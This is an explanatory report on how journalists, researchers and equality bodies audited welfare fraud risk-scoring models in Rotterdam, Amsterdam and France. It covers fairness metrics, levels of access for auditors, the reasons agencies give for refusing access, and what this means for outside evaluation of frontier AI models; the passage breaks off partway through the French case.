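# What outside audits of government risk-scoring models teach about evaluating AI systems without access

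## How welfare risk scores work and what outside auditors are refused

A welfare risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the likelihood of error or fraud in a state benefit recipient's case. The agency that pays the benefit uses the score to decide whom to investigate, because it cannot check everyone. City councils, national agencies and a number of US states have adopted such models because they expect ranking cases to uncover more wrong payments per investigator than choosing cases at random.

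France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, calculates more than 13 million risk scores a month from the personal data of more than 32 million people, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring. Each score lies between zero and one, and a higher score makes an investigation more likely, according to Amnesty International's *France* (2024). The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is also testing a model that picks claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review, as IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

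Agencies rarely let outsiders examine these models. Journalists, researchers, campaign groups and equality bodies (public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination) have audited some of them anyway, with whatever material they could get. Their experience is relevant to outsiders trying to evaluate the most capable commercial AI models, whose owners also limit access.

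### From past investigations to a score

A welfare risk model is trained on records of people the agency has already investigated. Each record lists a person's age, household, income, housing and perhaps a caseworker's assessment, along with a label for what the investigation found. In Rotterdam, the label "fraud" covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches of the rules, according to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated scoring systems across Europe. Even a perfect model trained on such a label would predict breaches of either kind, without distinguishing between them.

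Training is the search for a rule that reproduces the labels from the other columns. In the simplest models the rule is a set of weights. Each characteristic $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the model adds up the weighted characteristics and squeezes the total into a score between zero and one:

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

A positive weight on recent unemployment, for example, raises the score of every recipient who recently lost a job. The training program adjusts the weights until people labeled "fraud" tend to score high and the rest tend to score low.

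Other models use decision trees. A tree is a series of questions about one person, such as whether they are under 30 or moved house this year, and the answers lead to an end point with a value. One tree predicts poorly, so a "gradient boosting machine" adds up the values from hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the ones before it. Rotterdam's had 500. Anyone can read a list of twenty weights, but nobody can tell from reading 500 trees how they score a given person, because the effect of one characteristic may depend on many others. An auditor has to run the model to find out.

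The agency then scores everyone on the benefit and investigates those above a high-risk threshold. In Rotterdam, the threshold was the top tenth of the ranking. A caseworker decides whether anything is wrong, and agencies cite this when critics call a model discriminatory. But the investigation itself is a burden. People can be required to hand over bank statements, or officials can visit their homes and go through their laundry.

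The label column is the weak point. An agency learns whether a case contains an error only if someone checks it, so the labels cover only the people whom earlier officials chose to check. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. Once a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have turned up for trial.

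Bias can enter this way without any official intending it. Rotterdam's training data included cases from random samples, anonymous tips and "theme investigations", which checked a whole category of people, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. To put numbers on a hypothetical example from Lighthouse Reports, suppose that men and women make errors equally often, but investigations find errors in 60 percent of cases that start with a tip and 20 percent of those that start with a theme investigation. If all the women in the file came in through tips and all the men through theme investigations, the file shows women with three times the men's error rate. The model learns that being a woman is a sign of fraud. The agency then investigates more women, finds more of their errors, and adds those to the next training file.

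An agency can guard against this with a random baseline. It checks randomly chosen cases to learn how common errors are when no model or informant picks the cases. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data were labeled as wrongdoers, compared with about 21 percent in the city's random sample. The training data therefore cannot be treated as representative of the city's welfare recipients, although the gap does not show which groups the selection hurt.

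### Four measures of fairness

Auditors can test in several ways whether a score treats two groups alike, and the results can conflict. In the measures below, $F = 1$ means the model flags a person, $Y = 1$ means the case actually contains an error, and $G$ is the person's group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out three of the four measures in similar notation. Lighthouse Reports used the other, controlled statistical parity, in Rotterdam.

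- Statistical parity: the model flags both groups at the same rate. $P(F=1 \mid G=A) = P(F=1 \mid G=B)$
- Controlled statistical parity: it flags both at the same rate when their other recorded characteristics, $C$, are equal. $P(F=1 \mid G=A, C=c) = P(F=1 \mid G=B, C=c)$
- Equal false positive rates: among people with nothing wrong in their case, it flags the same share of each group. $P(F=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(F=1 \mid Y=0, G=B)$
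- Predictive parity: among the people it flags, the same share of each group turns out to have an error. $P(Y=1 \mid F=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid F=1, G=B)$

The share in the last measure is the model's precision. Now take two groups of 500 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Cases with a real error | 50 | 100 |
| People flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Flagged correctly | 25 | 50 |
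| Flagged wrongly | 25 | 50 |
| Precision | 25/50 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Flag rate | 50/500 = 10% | 100/500 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 25/450 = 5.6% | 50/400 = 12.5% |

An agency can truthfully report that a flag means a 50% chance of an error in both groups, even though a blameless member of group B is more than twice as likely to be investigated as a blameless member of group A.

Nobody has made an arithmetical slip here, and better engineering would not remove the conflict unless the model became close to perfect. Chouldechova derives an equation that ties the quantities together. With $p$ for the share of a group that really has errors, PPV for precision, and FNR for the false negative rate (the share of real errors that the model misses):

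$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot (1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

In the example, precision is 50 percent and the model misses half the errors in each group, so the last two factors are the same for both groups and only $p$ differs. The equation gives a false positive rate of $0.1/0.9 \times 1 \times 0.5$, or 5.6 percent, for group A and $0.2/0.8 \times 1 \times 0.5$, or 12.5 percent, for group B. To lower B's rate to A's while keeping precision at 50 percent, the model would have to catch only about 22 of B's 100 errors instead of 50. It would then miss about 78 percent of the errors in B, compared with half of those in A.

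Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. Their first condition is calibration, which means that about 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group turn out positive. The second is that the groups have equal average scores among people who are positive, and the third is that they have equal average scores among people who are not. All three conditions can hold at once only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same underlying rate of positives. They can hold approximately only when the data come close to one of those two cases.

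Choosing a measure partly means choosing whose complaint counts. Lighthouse Reports noted in *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* that governments often prefer measures of how reliable a prediction is, while civil rights groups look at who bears the burden of investigations. The dispute over COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending, split the same way. The theorems do not excuse every disparity, because they take the underlying error rates as given. If an agency estimates those rates from its own past investigations, the estimates may only reflect where its investigators looked.

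Controlled statistical parity can also hide the discrimination an auditor is looking for. If the model penalises youth and group B is younger, the gap disappears when the auditor compares people of the same age, which shows that age explains the gap. If the model penalises poor language skills, comparing people with the same language skills also makes the gap disappear. But language skills can be a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnic origin, on which the law forbids discrimination. In that case, controlling for language hides discrimination by ethnic origin.

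### Who audits, and what each kind of evidence answers

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the term third-party auditor only for someone the audited organisation has not hired, including journalists, non-profits and regulators. In France, 25 organisations, including trade unions and groups of affected people, have now joined the challenge to the CNAF's model, and the Défenseur des droits, the national ombudsman and equality body, has sent the court an opinion that finds discrimination. Some agencies cooperate with auditors, as the Dutch student finance agency did when Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) studied a score that covered more than 250,000 students for *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. But *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency with five years of real decision data, still finds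 comparatively few independent evaluations of public systems in use.

What these auditors can establish depends on what they hold.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What did the agency intend, test and know? | Whether the model behaves as described |
| Query access | How does the score change when one input changes? | Who really received high scores, and whether they had errors |
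| Outcome records | Whom did the model flag, and how often was it right, group by group? | Why it flagged them |
| Source code | Which variables and rules does the system use? | The learned behaviour, unless the code contains the weights |
| Model file | What exact score does any given profile get, and by what route? | Whether people with that score really have errors |
| Training data | From whom did the model learn, and who is missing? | Which of many possible models the agency built from it |

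Query access alone is also called black-box access, while access to the working model itself is called white-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documentation, data and the developer's own test results. Cen and Alur regard query access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, because the same data and training code can produce models that behave quite differently, and only the trained model shows which one is in use. They concede that auditors can't learn what the developers intended from queries, which matters where the law takes intent into account.

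For fairness, though, how much data an auditor has may matter more than how deeply the auditor can see into a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with varying gaps between two groups. They then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate each gap from between 4 and 100 queries, with or without access to the classifier's internals. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. The classifiers were toy models with five input features, and the auditors had to measure the gap, not explain it, but checking statistical parity requires only that measurement.

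Poor data can mislead an auditor. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending, using the records of about 25,000 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia. The true gap in flag rates between Black and white people was seven percentage points. When the simulated auditor received only 1,000 records, more than a tenth of the samples showed the wrong group as disadvantaged. With 500 records, a quarter did. Removing a single important variable before querying the model could also mislead the auditor. An agency that hands over a small or incomplete file may do more harm to an audit than one that hands over nothing, because it can claim to have been transparent.

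### The reasons agencies give for refusing

Most requests start under a freedom-of-information law, which requires a public body to release records unless an exemption applies. Agencies rely mainly on three exemptions.

Privacy is the most defensible reason for refusing auditors. Training data and outcome records describe real people's debts, illnesses and relationships, and removing names does not reliably prevent someone from recognising them. Rotterdam gave this reason for withholding its training data. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold totals for large groups. Three of the four fairness measures need only four counts for each group: people flagged and not flagged, with and without an error. Zaccour and colleagues tested what happens when an agency adds random noise to these counts under differential privacy, a method that limits what anyone can infer about a single person. With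 samples above 5,000 people, the results stayed reliable even under very strong protection.

The second reason is that fraudsters would game the system. Sweden's social insurance agency has even used this argument to withhold the number of people its models flagged. A UK tribunal examined the argument at length in *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), an appeal over the Department for Work and Pensions' data protection assessments of its fraud-detection tools. The department cited press reports of two large benefit frauds, but the tribunal noted that neither report suggested the criminals had used knowledge of how the department processes data. The tribunal still accepted the argument as common sense, comparing fraudsters to a thief who prefers a street without cameras, and dismissed the appeal. It also observed that most of the redacted text had nothing to do with bias.

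The camera analogy works for things a claimant can change or fake and for the exact level of a threshold, but not for sex or country of birth. A table of false positive rates would probably not help anyone evade a check either. French practice also weakens the analogy. According to a court submission by La Quadrature du Net (2026), the CNAF published the source code of its current model on 15 January 2026 and five days later filed a brief that still defended keeping that code secret.

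Agencies can also cite trade secrets when a private company built the model, which is common in the United States. Feathers's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained state contracts for a commercial fraud-detection product. The contracts required the vendor to deliver validation tests, but when the group asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them proprietary. Yet test results show how well a product works without revealing how to copy it. Rotterdam released its model file even though the consultancy Accenture had helped to build it.

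An agency can also decline to answer without citing an exemption. In October 2026 a British MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and for the referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, the legal term for traits such as sex, race and disability. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), contains no rates. The minister said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", which does not rule out a model that selects claims for staff to review.

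### How a frontier model differs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the best. A risk score turns a fixed list of facts about a person into one number for one purpose, and an investigation can later show whether the person was correctly flagged. A frontier model accepts almost any request, responds with text, code or actions, and may be used in ways its developer never foresaw. An auditor therefore has no complete list of inputs to vary and often no agreed right answer for counting errors.

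Frontier AI models belong to private companies, which freedom-of-information laws generally do not cover. But anyone can query a publicly released model, which welfare recipients cannot do with the systems that score them. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of frontier systems therefore rely on public products and information, and that a developer who grants more access can influence the work's timing, scope and publication. Queries may also reveal less about a language model than about a risk score. When Goyal and colleagues moved from measuring fairness gaps to detecting lies told by large language models, access to the internal activity of at least one layer became crucial.

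## Testing a working copy of the model: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outsiders have rarely got hold of a welfare agency's working model, but journalists did in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED obtained Rotterdam's model after the city had stopped using it, and published their tests in March 2023. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of Amsterdam's model, Smart Check. The city had opened the model to the journalists before its first live trial.

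### How the journalists got Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam began ranking its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with the model in 2017. In April 2021, *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), publicly warned that the model could produce biased outcomes, for example because it used low literacy, a proxy variable, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The auditors could not trace how officials had settled ethical questions. A 2021 letter to the city council from the trade union FNV and the civil rights coalition Platform Burgerrechten said the auditors had also found no documentation of how the algorithm worked.

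That June, a Dutch state secretary relayed the city's defense in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), a set of written answers to members of parliament. The city's internal auditors had concluded that the developers had thought carefully about bias, and that the input contained no protected grounds "such as nationality". The list of variables that the journalists obtained contradicts the general claim that the input contained no protected grounds, because it includes gender and marital status, on which Dutch equal treatment law forbids discrimination.

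The journalists sent more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across Europe. They learned to split up requests to agencies that seemed hostile, asking for technical documents before code. Rotterdam was the most open from the start. It answered the first request with the code used to train the model, the variables and their relative importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. But the code only described how to build a model, and the response did not include the file that calculates the scores.

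The dispute over that file took another year, as the journalists recount in Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023). The city argued that fraudsters could use the file to game the system. The journalists replied that its most influential variable was age, which nobody can change. In side negotiations, officials offered to create artificial data on which the journalists could train a similar model, but this would have been a poor substitute for the model that had scored people. Officials later offered to let them run tests on the real data on an isolated computer in the city's "basement". Both offers fell through.

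In September 2022 an independent appeals committee heard the case. The chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later, officials invited the journalists to city hall and agreed to hand over the model. The journalists believe the side negotiations were decisive, though Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also mentions the prospect of court action.

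The city never agreed to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent an HTML file with a histogram for each variable. When the journalists opened the file's source code, they found the rows of data used to draw the charts. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes, but they described real people. PS News (2023), which carried the WIRED story, reports that the training set contained 12,707 past investigations.

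The journalists moved the files to a secure location and restricted access. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, they decided to use the data under the exemption for journalism in European data protection law and to delete it after publication. Rotterdam confirmed the leak, said that "this should not have happened", reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists later wrote that the leak had made their experiment more robust but that they could have run it without the data. In that case, any population they invented to score would have been based only on the histograms, which show how common each trait is but not which traits occur together.

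### Scoring the same people twice

The model takes 315 inputs about a person and passes them through 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. Rotterdam investigated people in the top tenth of the ranking, about 1,000 a year on average. The journalists had no records of who those people were, so they counted a score as high-risk if it would fall in the top tenth of scores in the training data.

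They first scored everyone in the training data without changing any details, then compared the scores of men and women, parents and people without children, and so on for each variable. This tests statistical parity, but another trait that is more common in one group may cause any gap.

To isolate a trait, the journalists then made two copies of the whole dataset. In one they changed everyone's gender to male and in the other to female, leaving the other columns alone. The model scored both copies. Every person now had two scores that differed only because of the recorded gender. If $f$ is the model, $c_i$ stands for everything else recorded about person $i$, and there are $n$ people, the average effect of gender is

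$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(\text{woman}, c_i) - f(\text{man}, c_i)\right]$$

Comparing how many people in the same two copies cross the threshold as women and how many as men also tests controlled statistical parity. The averaging matters because being a woman may raise some people's scores much more than others'.

Most variables were harder to handle than gender. For the number of days someone had lived at an address, the journalists made separate copies of the data with everyone set to 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 days. They chose exact values because a tree splits people at an exact cut-off, which a range could straddle. Some variables also had to change together. A person with "parent" set to true must have at least one child, and someone who moves into one of the nine recorded districts must leave another. The journalists worked out more than 130 such dependencies from the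 code and the data, and called them business rules.

The auditors repeated every test on synthetic data. A statistical program learned the patterns in the training data and generated records of artificial people with similar patterns. This addressed the worry that a model may behave unusually on the records it was trained on. It did not make the data more representative, because the program would also reproduce any skew in the training data.

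Other auditors should be careful with synthetic data, because in Rotterdam it also gave the wrong answer about which sex the model flagged more often. When the journalists compared women and men as they appeared in each file, the model flagged women more often in the real file but men slightly more often in the synthetic one. When they changed only gender, being a woman raised scores in both files, so the synthetic data was good enough for finding out how the model responded to gender. Zaccour and colleagues warn that synthetic data can introduce artifacts and lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities.

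### What raised a score

For several traits, the two kinds of comparison gave noticeably different results.

| Trait | Real people compared | Altered copies compared |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher; 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
| Having children | Parents in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data | With one child, 1.09 times the expected share |
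| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as someone who passed 720 days earlier |

Parenthood itself therefore accounts for only a small part of why the model flagged parents so often. Other things parents tend to have in common, such as a past relationship, explain much of the rest. The model also penalized being a woman, but something else about the women in the file lowered their scores and partly hid that penalty. Lighthouse Reports suggests it could be their better Dutch.

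About 20 of the 315 variables concerned language. When the journalists set all the relevant variables to poor Dutch for everyone, the model flagged people 2.22 times as often as when everyone had good Dutch. Most people on municipal welfare nationally have a migrant background; Statistics Netherlands classes 51 percent as "non-Western" and another 9 percent as "Western". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin. However, the effect varied among migrants. The model flagged disproportionately few Turkish speakers and disproportionately many people with the language code "0", which the city could not explain.

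Age had the largest effect. Changing only a person's age could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. But this pattern was based on very few young people. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880.

The journalists also tested selected combinations of traits, since they could not try every combination of 315 variables. They built profiles from traits that had raised scores individually and from interviews with people the city had investigated. One profile was a mother with long-standing money problems, which the model flagged almost three times as often as men with the opposite traits. Another was an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home with three others in Delfshaven, a district where most residents have a migrant background. When the journalists combined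 the two profiles and gave everyone in the dataset the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26 percent crossed the threshold, over five times as many as when they made everyone a single Dutch man.

That last ratio is easy to misread. The journalists picked traits they already knew to raise scores, so it measures how far apart two people's scores can be under the model. The typical difference between a migrant and a Dutch-born recipient in Rotterdam may have been much smaller.

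Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that scrutiny of the categories in Rotterdam's algorithm could have identified its biases before the city used it. They have a point about gender and language, and the Court of Audit had singled out low literacy two years before the journalists published. But a list of variables alone does not show which ones matter. Whether a person was single looks like an obvious source of bias but had little effect, while the length of their current or last relationship did have an effect. A reader of the list also could not have known that gender would count for far less than age.

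### What the Rotterdam test could not establish

The leaked rows lacked the labels that recorded whether each investigation had found a violation, so the journalists could not calculate false positive rates or predictive parity for any group. They could show that the model penalized people for being women, but not whether it flagged innocent women more often than innocent men. A defender of the model could reply that some groups break the rules more often and that a useful score should reflect this. Labels alone would not have settled the question, because the city had not chosen most of the cases it investigated at random. The best test would have used labels from the random sample, and the journalists did not know which rows belonged to it.

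The journalists' evidence on overall accuracy came from the city's own documents. Rotterdam had found its model to be 50 percent more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a violation, and random checks find one in 21 cases out of 100, investigating people the model flagged would find one in about 32. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the city's figure is right, since about ten extra findings per 100 investigations is a real gain. But about two in three people flagged would still have done nothing wrong, even counting honest mistakes as violations.

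The unrepresentative data affected the results in two ways. About half of the people in the dataset had a recorded violation, so scores in it were higher than in the city as a whole, and the journalists' threshold was too high. They tried several other thresholds and got similar patterns, but the percentages changed a lot. With a threshold closer to the city's real one, nearly half of the dataset was labelled high-risk when everyone in it was given the traits of a migrant mother. The average effect of a trait also depends on the other characteristics of the people in the dataset. In a population with more young people, the effect of gender might have been larger or smaller.

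Some of the people in the altered copies were implausible. The business rules excluded contradictions, such as a parent with no children, but allowed unlikely combinations, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The training data probably included few people like that, so the model's scores for them are weak evidence of how it treated real recipients.

Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the journalists had only the version from 2020 and 2021. About 70 percent of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 version. This overlap makes similar behaviour in earlier years plausible, but retraining can give the same variables different effects.

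Rotterdam largely accepted the findings. It had received the method and results three weeks before publication, and it said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It also agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The code suggests that the city could have known much sooner. The developers had written a script to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented among those flagged, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

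### Amsterdam invites the journalists in

When the journalists sent Amsterdam a similar request in 2023, the city disclosed its code and documents immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the city did so because officials had made a great effort to build a fair model and were confident that they had succeeded.

Smart Check scored new welfare applications, while Rotterdam's model scored people already receiving welfare. Caseworkers decided which applications looked suspicious enough for the investigations department, and Amsterdam wanted a model to take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. The model used 15 characteristics, including a person's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which essentially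 learns a separate curve for each characteristic and adds up the values, so staff can see what contributed to a score. Anyone scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

Amsterdam trained its model on about 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review. The label was "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that applying it involved subjective judgment. A "false positive" is therefore someone the model flagged but whose file, in a city employee's opinion, did not need investigating.

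To audit outcomes, the journalists needed the real applicants' records, which European data protection law prevented the city from sharing. The two sides agreed on remote access, in which the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals that identified nobody. For each group by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, the totals showed how many people the model had rightly and wrongly flagged, and how many it had rightly and wrongly cleared, before and after the city tried to remove bias. The journalists lacked these counts in Rotterdam.

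Lighthouse Reports had to trust the numbers the city returned. It saw no sign that they were false and found that they largely matched internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures for the revised model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain.

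### The bias tests before and after reweighting

Amsterdam tested the first version on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. In the May 2022 results, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

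The city also measured its caseworkers' errors the same way as the model's, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite groups from the model.

How large the model's bias looked depended on the measure. The city's figures for the original model allow a comparison.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
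| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

The city chose to equalize the second row, which it called the false positive share. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that each group should bear an equal part of that harm. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent worse off by this measure, and 70 percent worse off by the false positive rate, which counts only people with nothing to investigate. They fared better than Dutch applicants on precision, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often justified.

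The first two of those figures differ because the groups contained different proportions of blameless people. With $p$ for the share of a group whose applications deserved investigation,

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - p)$$

The table implies that the blameless share, $1-p$, was about 53 percent for Dutch applicants and 40 percent for non-Dutch ones. Suppose the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly investigated to 13.7 percent, the same as for Dutch applicants. About 34 percent of blameless non-Dutch applicants would still have been investigated, compared with 26 percent of blameless Dutch applicants. Equalizing the city's measure spreads wrongful investigations evenly over whole groups, but a blameless applicant would probably care more about the false positive rate.

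To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, changing how much each record influenced what the model learned. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data.

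Reweighting worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city did not know about the gap for parents because it had not checked for parenthood. The journalists found it through the tests they sent.

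Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He wrote to officials that removing the average bias against migrants would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes. Dividing people into more specific groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes the tests less reliable.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

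In mid-2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

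The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on the first population will give scores that are too high in the second, and a higher threshold would have corrected much of this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research which found that measured gaps between groups can be very uncertain at ordinary dataset sizes, especially when the groups differ in size. The pilot showed that the city could not rely on its earlier result, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a stable bias against women.

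Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the council he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

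Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His objection is fair on bias, but the pilot had also failed to show any gain in accuracy, so the city had little reason to exchange one set of biases for another.

The official description of the model does not reflect any of this. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public register, lists the model as "out of use". Yet the text, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it can select applications for investigation better than staff can. A researcher with only this entry would conclude that Amsterdam had stopped using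 a model that worked.

### The objections of the Participation Council

While the city was building Smart Check, its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, did not. It first saw the plan in the autumn of 2021. Its criticism led the city to reduce the number of variables and drop age, but the council withdrew from the process after six months.

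In March 2022, before the city had any bias results, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that scoring every applicant was "disproportionate" when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council wanted to know whether the model would help or hurt her. De Koning thought the council had "too much emotion" to ever agree, and that its members feared another scandal.

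The bias tests could not have resolved the proportionality argument, because even a model that flagged every group at the same rate would have scored all applicants to find a few. The city could have replied that caseworkers already screened every application and that a model would reduce the intrusion by cutting the number of investigations. In the pilot, however, the model increased that number. When the journalists asked van der Vliet about discrimination by caseworkers, she said her group had always called the existing system discriminatory.

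### What early access made visible

Amsterdam's records covered several stages of one model, so the journalists could see which groups gained and which lost from a single change, the reweighting. In Rotterdam they had only the last version of a retired system. They learned in detail how it scored people, but not what the developers had tried and rejected, although the city says it changed the selection of variables four times.

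Comparing a model with human judgment is also easiest before the model replaces the people doing the work. Once Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening in the pilot, the city could no longer compare the bias of the two on the same applications. Rotterdam's audit contains no such comparison, so it cannot show whether the model treated young mothers worse than the methods it supplemented, which included anonymous tips and checks on whole categories of people.

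Early access also lets auditors report while their findings can still change what happens to people. Feathers points out that the public waited six years, from 2017 to 2023, for a full picture of Rotterdam's model. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, after the Court of Audit's report and, by its own account, after internal tests had found bias that it could not remove. Some later accounts, including the Pulitzer Center story and the chapter by van Schie and colleagues, mistakenly credit the journalists with ending its use. The journalists' audit explained what had happened to people, but it came too late to spare anyone an investigation. Amsterdam also stopped its model because of its own testing, and the journalists published a year and a half later. They independently confirmed the city's account and added the finding about parents.

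Yet in tests on past applications before deployment, the reweighted model looked fairer and more accurate than the caseworkers, and the journalists' analysis confirmed the improvement in fairness. Only live use showed otherwise, so an auditor with access to the development process but not to the pilot's results would have given Smart Check a good report.

Agencies may also be least willing to give early access when it is most needed. Amsterdam shared its work because it expected to pass. Rotterdam, which had just been through a damaging audit, welcomed the journalists' findings but declined to share details of the replacement model it was developing. Gemeente.nu, a Dutch news site for local government, reported that a 2024 follow-up by the Court of Audit identified more than 60 potentially risky algorithms in the city and found that the public register was still incomplete.

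## Reading source code without the data: the French family benefits model

In France, outsiders obtained the formula that scores benefit recipients, but no records of real people to run it on. La Quadrature du Net and the newspaper Le Monde, which worked with Lighthouse Reports, could calculate a score for any household they could describe, but could not count how many real households fitted the description.

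### How the code came out

Lighthouse Reports first tried to examine the model in 2021, with Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group. The CNAF sent the source code with the variables blacked out, and an appeal failed, according to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*.

La Quadrature du Net (2022) made a more specific request. It asked for every variable with its cut-offs and coefficients, the variables the agency had tried and dropped during training, and the same details for every earlier version. The request for earlier versions turned out to matter most. The CNAF refused, and the group went to the Commission d'accès aux documents administratifs, which gives opinions in disputes over access to official documents. In December 2022 the commission found that the public was entitled to the old versions in full, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Application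 instituting proceedings* (2024).

In March 2023 the agency sent the group code for two old versions. The agency left out some variables from the 2014 version because they might "still be present in the model in force". Le Monde requested the code in June 2023 and received both old versions with every variable name visible, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*. It also received code for the model then in use, but the agency had replaced most of the variable names with labels such as "variable_1". Ten names were still legible, perhaps by mistake.

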